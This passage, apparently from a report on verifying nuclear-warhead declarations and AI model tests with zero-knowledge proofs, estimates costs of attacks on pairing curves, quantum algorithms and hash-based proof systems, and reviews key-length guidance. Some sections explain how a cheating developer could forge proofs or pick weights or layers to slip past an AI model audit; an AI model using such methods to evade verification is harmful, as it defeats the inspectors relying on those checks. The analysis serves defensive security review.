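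Researchers have not tested these figures near full scale. Gabrielle De Micheli, Pierrick Gaudry and Cécile Pierrot used the tower sieve on a 521-bit field in 2021. An extrapolation from that to fields of 3,048 or 4,572 bits could easily be wrong by several bits of security in either direction.

If one sieve operation costs as much as one Bitcoin hash, 2^100 of them would cost $279 billion, which is 28 times the agency programme but well within the national effort. As with Logjam, nearly all the work depends on the field, and everyone who uses BN254 uses the same field. After the precomputation, the state could therefore recover the secrets behind each new ceremony with comparatively little effort. Two states that suspected such an attack would have to change curves, because repeating their ceremony or choosing fresh generators would not stop it.

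The choice of curve thus changes the warhead system's security by about 20 bits. Perry and Zhukov wrote the system in ZoKrates, a toolkit for proofs of this kind, which uses BN254 by default. Their proofs are 384 bytes long, which is good but not conclusive evidence that they used BLS12-381 instead. A proof on BLS12-377, which ZoKrates also offers, would be the same size, and so would a 256-byte BN254 proof sent with four 32-byte public values. Perry and Zhukov have released their code, and a reviewer should confirm the curve from the commands that compile the rules and generate the parameters.

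### The warnings of December 2026

All these prices assume that no attack is better than the published ones, which is now in serious doubt for elliptic curves. The NSA (2026) named no algorithm when it announced the AI companies' discoveries on 2 December, but an accompanying advisory tells operators of sensitive government systems to look for certain kinds of cryptography, including pairings and elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521.

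Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography libraries of the Go programming language, infers that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than anyone thought. The list does not include RSA, and the advisory still allows RSA and P-384 as a stopgap. Valsorda also thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat without a big advance in quantum computers, and the agencies don't mention one.

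Others infer less from the same list. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, objects that earlier NSA guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the advisory would probably name them even without a new attack. Garrett (2026) adds in *What do we do with keys?* that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm in each family, and that omitting the others does not mean calling them insecure. By contrast, Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, told engineers to assume that RSA is affected as well, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Prince*. The experts Geller (2026) cites in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

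Some organisations have taken steps since the advisory that would be needlessly expensive if nothing were wrong, which makes Hurst's caution harder to justify than it would be on the advisory alone. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome intends to stop trusting certificate authorities whose keys use P-256, the most common 256-bit curve, from 15 March 2027. Websites with certificates from these authorities will have to replace them, or their visitors will see a full-page warning.

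The news for proof systems is worse. On 6 December the Ethereum Foundation, which supports development of the Ethereum blockchain, urged users of the privacy application Tornado Cash to withdraw their funds. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports the foundation's statement that today's computers can attack the application's underlying cryptography. Tornado Cash uses Groth16 proofs on BN254. A day later, Maldonado (2026) reported in *Buterin duda de la criptografía de validadores de Ethereum* that Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, had extended the warning to BLS12-381. The warhead system uses one of these two curves, and both are now doubted by people who depend on them.

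The foundation also said that ordinary wallets are safe, which is hard to reconcile with Valsorda's reading. Ethereum wallets sign with a 256-bit curve that has no useful pairing. If that curve is sound, P-256 should be too, and the weakness may lie in the finite field behind the pairing. There may also be more than one discovery, or the foundation may only mean that nobody can attack wallets yet. On 4 December, int08h (2026) noted in *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* that no public paper explained the weakness and that its extent was unknown, including for pairings.

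A treaty designer can take little comfort from the official reassurances, because the opponent in a treaty is a national security agency. The American agencies see no "immediate and widespread threat", but Valsorda suggests that this wording could describe an attack that works but that few organisations can afford. Martin reports that Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told journalists that criminals would probably be unable to exploit the discovery and that it would remain "the domain of national security".

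The public may not learn of the next discovery. int08h quotes a report that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions might break cryptography, specifically mentioning factoring and discrete logarithms.

Until someone publishes the attack, a reviewer has no figure to replace the estimates of 128 bits for a 256-bit curve and 117 to 126 bits for BLS12-381. A prudent reviewer would assume that a well-funded state can compute discrete logarithms on these curves. In that case, the hash commitments in the two nuclear designs would still bind their makers, but neither side could rely on the escrow's signatures, the warhead proofs or the AI test's Pedersen commitments.

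### What Shor's algorithm needs

Longer keys would no longer protect any of these systems against a large quantum computer. In 1994 Peter Shor showed how such a machine could factor numbers and compute discrete logarithms by finding the period of a repeating sequence. To factor 15, for example, we can use the remainders when powers of 7 are divided by 15. They repeat in the order 7, 4, 13, 1, so the period is 4. Raising 7 to half the period gives 7² = 49, and the numbers on either side of 49, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5 with 15, respectively. For a 2,048-bit number, the period is far too long to find by listing remainders, but a quantum computer can process all the exponents in superposition and use interference to find it.

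The running time of a quantum attack on RSA grows roughly with the cube of the key length. Breaking a 4,096-bit key would take about eight times as long as breaking a 2,048-bit key and would require about twice as many qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits. On an ordinary computer, the same increase in key length multiplies the work by about 2^40, or roughly a trillion.

Physical qubits make frequent errors, so a useful machine has to combine hundreds or thousands of them into each reliable "logical" qubit. This overhead accounts for most of the qubits in the estimates, and better designs have reduced it quickly. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated that factoring a 2,048-bit RSA number would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. Gidney's *How to Factor 2048 Bit RSA Integers with Less Than a Million Noisy Qubits* (2025) cut the estimated number of qubits by a factor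 of 20 but increased the running time to just under a week.

Breaking elliptic curves takes a smaller quantum computer, because their keys are shorter. Babbush and colleagues (2026) estimate that breaking a 256-bit curve takes fewer than 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million of the most resource-intensive type of operation. A machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could do that in minutes. Cain and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's Algorithm Is Possible with as Few as 10,000 Reconfigurable Atomic Qubits*, assume a machine whose qubits are individual atoms that can be moved around, which makes error correction more efficient.

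| Target | Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048-bit RSA | Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| 2,048-bit RSA | Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| 256-bit curve | Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
| 256-bit curve | Cain and colleagues, 2026 | 26,000 | A few days |

Real machines are much smaller. Willow, the chip Google used to demonstrate error correction in December 2024, has 105 qubits, nearly 5,000 times fewer than Babbush and colleagues' upper limit. In 2025 physicists at the California Institute of Technology held about 6,100 atoms in place as qubits, within a factor of five of the estimate in the last row, but storing atoms is much easier than running millions of accurate operations on them. All four estimates assume that the hardware will perform as well at full size as small devices do now. The estimates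 have fallen for seven years without anyone having to build a larger machine, and a state that designs a treaty to last thirty years should expect Shor's algorithm to work within that time.

Groth16 proofs reveal nothing about the hidden data, even to an opponent with unlimited computing power, provided the setup was honest. An inspecting state that had stored thirty years of warhead proofs could not use a quantum computer to extract the records from them. But it could use one to read any messages that the other side had encrypted with keys exchanged using elliptic curves or RSA. The two sides would also need to replace the proof system before a quantum computer could forge new proofs.

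### Why Grover's algorithm does much less damage

Hashes and ciphers face a different quantum attack. Lov Grover showed in 1996 that a quantum computer can search N possibilities in about 0.79 × √N steps. For a 128-bit key this is about 2^64 steps, so many people say quantum computers halve the security of every key. 2^64 operations cost about four dollars on the price list for ordinary hashing.

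Unlike an operation on a mining chip, each quantum step has to evaluate the whole cipher or hash function on error-corrected qubits, and the steps must run one after another. In Babbush and colleagues' design, a basic logical operation takes on the order of ten microseconds, and even a well-arranged evaluation of SHA-256 needs a long chain of them. At a generous thousand evaluations a second, a machine would take 460 million years to search for a 128-bit key.

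Dividing a quantum search of N possibilities among M machines makes it only √M times faster, because each machine has N/M possibilities to search and needs 0.79 × √(N/M) steps. A hundred machines therefore finish ten times sooner but do ten times as much work in total. To get from 460 million years down to ten, the attacker needs a speed-up of 46 million and therefore about 2 × 10^15 quantum computers. An ordinary brute-force search runs M times faster on M machines, with no increase in total work.

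Shor's algorithm needs only tens of millions of resource-intensive operations to break a 256-bit curve, so one machine can finish in minutes. Grover's algorithm needs 2^64 evaluations of an entire function to find a 128-bit key. A state with a thousand large quantum computers could read elliptic-curve traffic at will but would have no realistic prospect of finding such a key this way.

Gilles Brassard, Peter Høyer and Alain Tapp devised a quantum method that finds a collision in an n-bit hash in about 2^(n/3) steps, or 2^85 for a 256-bit hash. But it also needs a table of about 2^85 entries that the quantum computer can read in superposition. Bernstein calculated in 2009 that anyone who could afford such a memory would find the collision sooner by spending the money on ordinary processors running van Oorschot and Wiener's collision search. A 256-bit hash therefore keeps roughly 128 bits of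 security against a declaring state that wants two versions of a declaration with the same hash.

A designer who distrusts these estimates can use 256 bits for the long-term key from which a state derives all its random values. Grover's algorithm would then take 2^128 steps in sequence, and the key would be 16 bytes longer than a 128-bit key.

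## Computing the security level of a succinct proof

A proof system built only from hash functions does not rely on elliptic curves, and Shor's algorithm cannot break it. It may therefore suit a treaty better than Groth16. Its security level is harder to calculate, because it depends on several parameters of the proof and on who chooses the random questions the prover must answer.

### Live questions and private retries

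If inspectors choose the questions at random after the declaring state has committed to its data, the state gets one attempt at each false proof, and the inspectors see it fail. A soundness error of 2^−40, about one in a trillion, may then be enough. A state would need 10,000 false proofs to hide 50 warheads for ten years. Even if it submitted them all, the chance that any of them passed would be one in 110 million.

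The Fiat-Shamir transform derives the verifier's questions from a hash of everything the prover has committed to so far. If the questions would expose a false claim, a cheating prover can change something trivial, such as a random field, and hash again. If each attempt succeeds with probability ε, the probability that at least one of q attempts succeeds is about qε, as long as qε is well below one.

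The $10 billion agency programme can compute 2^95 Bitcoin hashes. If one attempt takes as much computation as two hashes, the programme can make 2^94 attempts.

| Soundness error | One attempt at live questions | 2^94 private attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2^−40 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | Certain success |
| 2^−80 | 1 in 1.2 × 10^24 | Certain success, with about 16,000 forgeries |
| 2^−100 | 1 in 1.3 × 10^30 | 1 in 64 |
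| 2^−128 | 1 in 3.4 × 10^38 | 1 in 17 billion |

A cheater facing a private error of 2^−40 would not need a large programme, because one machine as fast as an S21 XP would make 2^40 attempts in about a hundredth of a second.

If the inspectors supply a fresh number to be hashed along with everything else, a state can't start early, but it can still retry. In a week the agency programme could make about 2^86 attempts, giving it about one chance in 16,000 of forging a proof with 100-bit security.

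Live questions require the two sides to exchange messages for every proof, and the result convinces only the inspectors who asked. A third country asked to settle a dispute could not tell whether the inspectors had leaked their questions in advance. The declaring state might also fear that inspectors would choose questions to extract secrets. To prevent this, the inspectors could commit to a random number, the declaring state could reply with its own, and both could use the sum to generate the questions. The treaty would also have to limit repeats, since a state could blame failed proofs on faulty hardware and try again, and a thousand attempts would lower the security level by about ten bits.

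Live questions would be a small change to the AI test. Liang and colleagues already have the auditor wait for a commitment to the model before sending the test data, and the auditor could send the random questions over the same connection.

### How a hash-based proof works

Most hash-based proofs use FRI, a test that Eli Ben-Sasson and colleagues published in 2018, or one of its descendants. The prover writes the computation as a table, with a row for each step and a column for each variable. It treats each column as the values of a polynomial of degree less than the number of rows, and evaluates that polynomial at extra points. The resulting longer list of values is a codeword of a Reed-Solomon code, a type of error-correcting code. The code rate ρ is the length of the column divided by the length of the codeword, so at a rate of 1/2 the codeword is twice as long as the column.

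This redundancy makes small falsifications easy to detect. Two different polynomials of degree below d agree at fewer than d points, so two codewords at rate 1/2 differ in more than half of their positions. To show that the computation followed its rules, the prover calculates further columns by dividing one polynomial by another. If any row breaks a rule, the division leaves a remainder and the result is not a polynomial of low degree. A cheating prover therefore has to commit to something that is not a codeword, and succeeds only if the verifier fails to detect this.

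The prover commits to all the columns with Merkle trees. The verifier then sends random numbers, which the prover uses to combine the columns into one. FRI tests whether the combination is close to a codeword by repeatedly halving the number of coefficients in the polynomial. In 3 + 5x + 2x² + 4x³, for example, the even powers give 3 + 2y and the odd powers, divided by x, give 5 + 4y, where y stands for x². If the verifier sends the random number 10, the prover adds ten times the odd part to the even part and gets 53 + 42y, which has half as many coefficients.

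The verifier can check this folding step at a single point. The original polynomial equals 14 at x = 1 and −4 at x = −1. Half the sum of these values is 5 and half their difference is 9, so the folded polynomial should equal 5 + 10 × 9 = 95 at y = 1, which matches 53 + 42 = 95. Twenty-five foldings shrink a polynomial with 33 million coefficients to a constant, which the prover sends. The verifier then picks random positions, called queries, and follows each one through all the foldings.

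### What one query is worth

If the prover's data differ from every codeword in at least a fraction δ of positions, one query misses the errors with probability at most 1 − δ. Each query therefore adds at least −log2(1 − δ) bits of security, and the bits from separate queries add up. A query adds more bits if the analysis can assume a larger δ.

Ethereum's *soundcalc*, a calculator for such proof systems, distinguishes two ranges of δ for which theorems exist. Up to (1 − ρ)/2, at most one codeword lies within that distance of the data, which makes the analysis simple. Between (1 − ρ)/2 and the Johnson bound, 1 − √ρ, several codewords may be that close, but provably only a few. Many designers conjectured that the test works almost up to 1 − ρ. The prover and verifier never use δ, so the same proof gets a different security level depending on which range of δ the reviewer accepts.

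The table gives the bits per query and the queries needed for 80 bits. The figures for the Johnson bound are slightly optimistic because δ has to stay below the bound.

| Code rate | Unique decoding (proven) | Johnson bound (proven) | Old conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.415 bits, 193 queries | 0.5 bits, 160 queries | 1 bit, 80 queries |
| 1/4 | 0.678 bits, 118 queries | 1 bit, 80 queries | 2 bits, 40 queries |
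| 1/16 | 0.913 bits, 88 queries | 2 bits, 40 queries | 4 bits, 20 queries |

The last column is an upper bound on the security that any theorem could establish. A polynomial of degree below d can go through any d points, so at rate 1/2 a cheater can always match a codeword in half of the positions and pass each query with probability 1/2.

A lower rate saves queries, but the prover has to compute and hash longer codewords.

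### One parameter set by hand

OpenVM is a zkVM, a virtual machine that can prove it ran an ordinary program correctly. Cantina's security review *OpenVM v1.5.0* checked a set of parameters that the developers described as giving 100 proven bits. One option uses a code rate of 1/2 and 193 queries. Each query contributes 0.415 bits under unique decoding, so the queries together give 80.1 bits.

Another 20 bits come from grinding. Before the prover learns the query positions, it has to find a number that, when hashed with the proof so far, gives a hash starting with 20 zero bits. An honest prover does this once, using about a million hashes, but a cheater has to repeat the work for every new set of positions it tries. The queries and grinding together give 100.1 bits.

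The random numbers that combine the columns can also be unlucky, so that errors in different columns cancel and the combination looks like a codeword. The number of unlucky choices is roughly the rows times the columns, and the chance of hitting one is that product divided by the size of the field, the number system from which the verifier draws. OpenVM works with a 31-bit prime p, called BabyBear, and draws random numbers from a field with p^4 elements, or 2^123.6. The largest table has 2^25 rows and 30,000 columns, which multiply to 2^39.9. That leaves 83.8 bits of security, and another 16 bits of grinding at this stage bring the total to 99.8. Cantina, which used a slightly smaller value for the field size, calculated 99.61.

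A cheater can choose which stage to attack, so the level is the lowest of these figures. While trying to fix the missing fraction of a bit, OpenVM's developers found that they had left a larger error out of their calculation. One step checks the polynomials' values at a random point outside the table. The new version allows tables with 2^27 rows, and two polynomials of that degree can agree at nearly 2^27 points, so the check can miss a false proof with a probability of up to about 2^−96.6. The developers added another round of grinding to bring the level back above 100 bits.

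The hash function also limits the proof's security, because a prover who found a collision in a Merkle tree could open one position to two values and show whichever passed the verifier's check. OpenVM's trees use hashes of eight BabyBear elements, about 247 bits, so finding a collision takes 2^123.6 evaluations and the hash isn't the weakest part here. A 160-bit hash would limit the whole proof to about 80 bits of security, however many queries it used.

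Designers want more security from each query because fewer queries make a smaller proof. Each query needs one Merkle path for the original codeword and one for every folded codeword. If the original codeword has 2^26 positions, these paths contain 26 + 25 + … + 1 = 351 hashes, or 11 KB. The paths for 193 queries take 2.2 MB before compression, compared with 0.9 MB for the 80 queries that suffice under the conjecture.

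Live questions could save nearly as much without relying on any conjecture. If a hash supplied all the earlier random numbers and inspectors chose only the final query positions, a cheater would get one attempt at the queries. The queries would then need to provide 40 bits of security rather than 80, which takes 97 queries and no grinding. The earlier stages would still need their full security level, because the prover could retry them in private.

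Grinding could add many more bits of security in a treaty than in commercial systems. Bitcoin mining machines do this kind of search, and one S21 XP computes 2^50 hashes in about four seconds. If the two sides put the puzzle into the format of a Bitcoin block header, an honest state could add 50 bits at each stage with one off-the-shelf miner. A cheater could use the same hardware, but would need 2^50 hashes for every attempt.

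### The conjecture that failed

In October 2025 the documentation of Starknet, a blockchain network that runs on such proofs, listed security levels of 96 bits for the proof systems RISC Zero and S-two and 100 bits for SP1, OpenVM and Stone. Such figures generally relied on the proximity gaps conjecture. A proximity gap exists if either all random combinations of several columns are close to the code or almost none are. Without this gap, a cheater might commit to columns far from any codeword and still have a fair chance that their combination looked acceptable. Mathematicians had proved the gap up to the Johnson bound, and the conjecture extended it almost to 1 − ρ.

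The Ethereum Foundation offered a prize for settling the question. Veridise's *Proximity Gap and Correlated Agreement* describes the results that followed. Six related papers appeared within a week in November 2025, and three disproved the conjecture, as Mohnblatt explains in *Proximity Gaps* (2025). One was by Benjamin Diamond and Angus Gruen, another by Elizabeth Crites and Alistair Stewart, and the third by Ben-Sasson, who had helped invent FRI, with four co-authors. All three showed that some parameters close to 1 − ρ are unsafe.

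Crites and Stewart's paper and Ben-Sasson's also linked the region that is still uncertain to list decoding, an open problem in coding theory. The problem is to determine how many errors a message can contain before the list of possible originals grows too long to be useful. Proving the test secure in the uncertain region would be about as hard as solving that problem, so a quick answer seems unlikely.

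The refutation itself reduces security only modestly. The known upper limit for list decoding lies just below 1 − ρ. At rate 1/2 in a field of 2^124 elements, it is about 1/2 − 1/124, or 0.492. Each query then provides −log2(0.508), or 0.977 bits of security instead of 1, so a designer needs 2.4 percent more queries. Mohnblatt likewise estimates that proofs grow by two to three percent if designers switch to the nearest parameters that nobody has disproved. Using parameters in the proven range doubles the proof size but hardly changes the prover's work.

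Kadianakis (2025), in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, wrote for the Ethereum Foundation that an advertised 100 bits might really be 80. A system with rate 1/2, 80 queries and 20 bits of grinding shows what is at stake:

| What one query is worth | Security level | Cost of that many Bitcoin hashes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit (old conjecture) | 100 bits | $279 billion |
| 0.977 bits (revised conjecture) | 98 bits | $70 billion |
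| 0.75 bits | 80 bits | $266,000 |
| 0.5 bits (Johnson bound) | 60 bits | 25 cents |

This system would have 80 bits of security if the truth lay halfway between the old conjecture and the Johnson bound. No theorem shows that it does, and in December 2025 soundcalc still based its figure for the best known attack on an older conjecture about simple attacks. But research was moving in the attacker's favour. The podcast Zero Knowledge lists a follow-up paper by Giacomo Fenzi and Antonio Sanso. According to its title, proofs over small fields, which include BabyBear, "are less sound than conjectured".

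A blockchain company may accept the risk of relying on a conjecture that many experts have tried and failed to break. In a treaty, an unpublished result by the other state's mathematicians could lower the 98 bits by an unknown amount, perhaps until forging a proof costs almost nothing. Such a result could not lower a security level that follows from a theorem, unless it also broke the hash function or the transform that supplies the questions. This protection is worth doubling the proof's size, because inspectors can store large files.

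OpenVM went back to unique decoding, although the Johnson bound would have required 33 fewer queries. In the first proof of the proximity gap up to that bound, from 2020, the error from combining columns grew with the square of the number of rows. For 2^25 rows, this reduces the security provided by a 124-bit field by at least 50 bits. Later papers improved the estimate, and soundcalc includes recent results.

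### The targets for 2026

The Ethereum Foundation cares about this because it wants the network to check proofs of its blocks instead of re-executing them. Kadianakis reports that in nine months, developers of the zkVMs that produce these proofs cut the proving time from 16 minutes to 16 seconds and the cost by a factor of 45. The Foundation then turned from speed to security and set three deadlines. Teams were to describe their systems in soundcalc by the end of February 2026, reach 100 proven bits with proofs of at most 600 KiB by the end of May, and reach 128 proven bits with proofs of at most 300 KiB by the end of the year. Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis moved the last deadline to early December in *zkEVM Security Sprint* (2026).

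OpenVM is the best-documented success. Sun (2026), in *Formally Verifying the OpenVM RISC-V Extension*, announced that version 1.5.0 had reached 100 bits of proven security in February, more than three months before the deadline. OpenVM's developers then replaced its proof system with SWIRL, which builds on WHIR, a successor to FRI that needs fewer queries. zkSecurity's *Audit of OpenVM 2.0* (2026) covers SWIRL. In *SP1 Hypercube Is Now Live on Mainnet*, the rival developer Succinct said only that it was working with the Foundation on soundcalc and the later targets. The 128-bit results are due this month, so a treaty designer should not yet assume that a finished system offers that level.

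The OpenVM example shows roughly what 128 bits require. Drawing random numbers from a field with p^5 elements, or 2^154.5, leaves 114.7 bits after the loss from combining columns, and 16 bits of grinding raise this to 130.7. With 20 bits of grinding, the queries must supply the other 108 bits, which takes 261 queries at rate 1/2. Their Merkle paths take up 2.9 MB, ten times the size limit. The hashes also need nine elements instead of eight, because eight elements hold 247 bits, which gives just under 124 bits of collision resistance.

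Teams get proofs below the size limit with recursion, in which one proof shows that the prover has checked another, larger proof. The last proof covers a smaller table, so a lower code rate is practical. A treaty may not need such small proofs. At 300 KiB each, the 110 million proofs that 30 years of warhead records might require would fill 34 TB. This is about 800 times the storage that Groth16 proofs would need, but it still fits on a few disks.

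Errors like the one in OpenVM are easy to make, which is a good reason to use a shared calculator. Symbolic Software (2026) describes a project to redo soundcalc in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Each figure in a report becomes a theorem about exact fractions instead of a rounded calculation. Two states could each run the checker without trusting the other's arithmetic. They would still need to confirm that the software they use has the same parameters as the calculation.

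### Adding up many proofs

A large computation often needs more than one proof, and the errors add up. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer of a language model separately and links the layers with SHA-256 hashes. A model with L layers needs L + 2 sets of proofs, including those for the input and output. The total error is at most the sum of these proofs' errors plus the chance of breaking one of the links. If each term is at most 2^−128, the total is at most 3(L + 2) × 2^−128. For 32 layers, that is 102 × 2^−128, or 3 × 10^−37. The base-2 logarithm of 102 is 6.7, so the system has about 121 bits of security.

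That figure is a safe upper bound on the error, and the real loss is probably smaller. A developer who falsifies one layer has to get past the check on that layer, and the other 33 checks don't make that easier. Each private retry targets only one proof, so having more proofs doesn't give a cheater more attempts. The sum matters more for live questions, where every false proof brings a new chance. If a state submitted 110 million false proofs with an error of 2^−40 each, the chance that at least one passed would be about one in 10,000.

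A seven-bit difference is also a minor concern for NanoZK, which relies on discrete logarithms on a 255-bit curve. If the December warnings about such curves are right, its actual security level could be much lower than 121 bits.

Skipping checks lowers the security level far more than combining many checks does. Wang suggests that auditors with little time could verify only the layers to which the model's output is most sensitive, as measured by a statistical score. With half the checks, this covers 62 percent of the total sensitivity of Phi-2, a 32-layer model, compared with 51 percent for a random choice. Wang presents the method as a way to save effort and says that full soundness requires checking every layer. Against a state, the saved effort would not justify the lost security. If auditors check a random half of the layers, a developer who falsifies one layer escapes detection half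 the time, which amounts to one bit of security. If auditors choose layers by score, the developer can compute the same scores and falsify a layer that the auditors will skip.

The components of a zkVM differ more from one another than the layers of a language model do. The software cuts a long program into segments, passes values between tables, tracks memory and merges the proofs by recursion. Khovratovich and colleagues point out that the whole system may be unsound even if each component is sound, because developers often leave the assumptions that connect the components unstated. They ask every team for a written security argument for the whole system. The Ethereum Foundation's *Towards a zkVM architecture whitepaper* (2026) sets out what these documents must contain so that outsiders can review them.

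As a last step, several zkVMs can wrap their final hash-based proof in a short proof that uses a pairing curve, because Ethereum programs can check the short proof with little computation. The short proof is no more secure than the curve, and Abrams reported that the Ethereum Foundation had warned about this kind of cryptography. Inspectors who can handle a proof of a few megabytes should ask for the hash-based one.

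### Hash functions made for proofs

The choice of hash function affects how much work recursion takes, because to check a hash-based proof inside another proof, the prover has to show that it evaluated thousands of hashes correctly. SHA-256 rotates and mixes single bits, and Wang gives about 25,000 constraints for one evaluation. Poseidon, the function that Perry and Zhukov suggested for the warhead passport, needs far fewer because it uses the arithmetic of the proof system. Each round adds constants to a few field elements, raises some or all of them to a small power such as the fifth, and mixes them with a matrix. In most rounds, only one element is raised to a power, which reduces the number of constraints further.

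This simple structure also lets attackers write the whole function as polynomial equations and try to solve for an input. The Ethereum Foundation has offered prizes for breaking weakened versions of Poseidon, and in 2025 Ziyu Zhao and Jintai Ding won some of them with a faster way to find the roots of very large polynomials. They report speeding up this kind of attack by a factor of thousands. The versions they broke have fewer rounds than the real function, which no one has publicly broken. Still, such a large improvement in a single paper suggests that the research has not settled.

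In November 2026 the Ethereum Foundation's own researchers compared Poseidon and its successor Poseidon2 with four conventional hash functions and recommended Keccak-256, a close relative of SHA3-256 (Danga, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'*). They wanted a function with "the largest public body of cryptanalysis", so that only completely new techniques could break it. They rejected BLAKE3, which is faster to prove, because fewer people have studied it and it has only seven rounds.

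Speed measurements weaken the case for Poseidon in a treaty. The Foundation's software can prove more than 500,000 evaluations of Keccak's core function per second. Even if hashing accounted for all 23 million constraints in the warhead system, that would be only about 920 evaluations of SHA-256. The comparison is rough because the functions and hardware differ, but a modern proof system using a conventional hash should handle a row of the passport in well under a minute. A design that needs Poseidon for recursion should still keep it out of the commitments. A break in Poseidon would then let a state forge proofs until the two sides changed the function, but would not let it reopen its old declarations to new contents.

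### Forgeries that larger parameters do not prevent

All these levels assume that the prover cannot influence the questions except by trying again. That assumption fails if programmers leave a public value, such as the total number of warheads, out of the hash, because the prover can then learn the questions first and choose a total that fits them. Trail of Bits' *Coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities affecting Girault, Bulletproofs, and PlonK* (2022) named this flaw Frozen Heart and warned that it can affect any proof system that uses the transform carelessly. Hashing everything fixes the flaw, and reviewers can check that the code does this.

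Proven bits also don't cover the program that runs on top of the proof system. Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 2*, describe how an AI auditor found that one of OpenVM's libraries lacked a check, which let a prover forge any pairing equation. The developers fixed it in version 1.6.0.

*How to Prove False Statements*, a 2025 paper by Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov, describes a more fundamental problem. It presents an attack on a widely studied proof system based on the GKR protocol, which checks a computation layer by layer. The attack doesn't rely on a programming mistake and works with any hash function used to generate the questions.

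The attack uses a program that itself computes the verifier's hash function. Given the prover's commitment as an input, the program can calculate the verifier's question in advance and produce false values that satisfy the check at that point. The cheater needs no retries, so extra queries, a larger field or a longer hash would not prevent the attack. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov also showed that for any program and any output, a cheater can write an equivalent program and produce an accepted proof that it gives that output.

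The cheater needs some control over the program. Inspectors would be fairly safe if they wrote the warhead rules themselves, but not if they accepted an "optimised" version from the other side. An extra hash evaluation might be hard to spot, because the rules have to hash commitments anyway. The two sides can make the attack harder by generating the questions with a different function that takes more sequential steps than the program can perform.

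The AI test is less obvious. Liang and colleagues also work backwards through the model layer by layer. The architecture is fixed, but the developer chooses the weights, which can make a network compute almost any function that its depth allows. A model with a few dozen layers is probably too shallow for SHA-256, which has 64 rounds that must run in sequence, but a simpler hash function designed for proofs might fit. Live questions would remove the doubt, since no choice of weights can predict a random number the auditor has not yet drawn.

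## Reading official key-length guidance

Government standards don't cover proof tests such as FRI, but they do cover the hash functions, keys and signatures used alongside them. NIST publishes the most widely used tables in Special Publication 800-57. Revision 5 is in force, and Barker and Barker drafted Revision 6 in December 2025. The main equivalences, all in bits, are:

| Security level | Hash output, against collisions | Hash output, used with a secret key | RSA modulus | Elliptic curve |
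|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | – | 1,024 | 160 |
| 112 | 224 | – | 2,048 | 224 |
| 128 | 256 | 160 | 3,072 | 256 |
| 192 | 384 | 224 | 7,680 | 384 |
| 256 | 512 | 256 | 15,360 | 512 |

A 256-bit hash appears in two rows because a state looking for a collision can choose both inputs, which makes its search easier than guessing a secret key. In the warhead passport, the first hash column applies to the commitments, and the second applies to the function that derives every random value from one long-term key. SHA-256 provides 256 bits of security in that function only if the key is at least 256 bits long and comes from a random number generator of the same strength.

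Barker and Barker warn that the weakest component sets the security level. If someone backs up a 256-bit key by encrypting it with a 128-bit one, the longer key has only 128 bits of security from then on. A signature scheme rated at 256 bits drops to 128 if the signer hashes messages with SHA-256. A treaty reviewer should apply this rule to each attack separately, because a hash that is too short lets the declaring state change its declarations but doesn't help the inspecting state read them.

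### The retirement dates

The draft of Revision 6 no longer contains dates. NIST keeps them in SP 800-131A, which Barker and Roginsky (2024) proposed to revise in *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths*. An agency may use a "deprecated" algorithm if the owner of the data accepts the risk. It may not use a "disallowed" one, except sometimes to read or check data protected earlier, which is called "legacy use".

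Federal agencies had to stop making new signatures at the 80-bit level at the end of 2013. The minimum is now 112 bits. Barker and Roginsky propose retiring 224-bit hashes at the end of 2030. NIST had planned to disallow 112-bit public-key systems on the same date. In *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024) proposed only deprecating them then, because agencies would soon have to replace all their RSA and elliptic-curve systems. The rows of their draft in *NIST's Roadmap* keep systems of 128 bits or more acceptable until 2035.

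Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026) published the final version on 27 October, and it is stricter. Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026) reports that NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic curves of every approved size after 2030, and EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) reports that NIST will disallow them after 2035. The other two revisions were still drafts in the spring of 2026.

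Some federal systems face earlier deadlines. *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), an executive order issued in June, requires agencies to use post-quantum methods to establish keys by the end of 2030 and to sign by the end of 2031. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes this as moving the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, but the order covers only high-value and high-impact systems. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports that Canada, Australia, Japan and the UK have set milestones between 2028 and 2030.

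These are the last dates for using an algorithm at all, but data usually has to stay secret after it is encrypted. In Barker and Barker's example, an algorithm is secure until the end of 2050, so the owner of data that must stay secret for ten years should stop encrypting with it at the end of 2040. By the same rule, a state using an elliptic-curve key exchange to send data that must stay secret for 30 years should have sent it by the end of 2005.

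Moody and colleagues reach the same conclusion using Mosca's theorem. If data must stay secret for X years and a migration takes Y years, the migration has to begin before X + Y exceeds the number of years until a large quantum computer exists. They expect new standards to take 10 to 20 years to reach most systems, so for a 30-year secret, X + Y is at least 40. The rule doesn't apply to authentication or to treaty proofs, which only have to be secure when somebody checks them.

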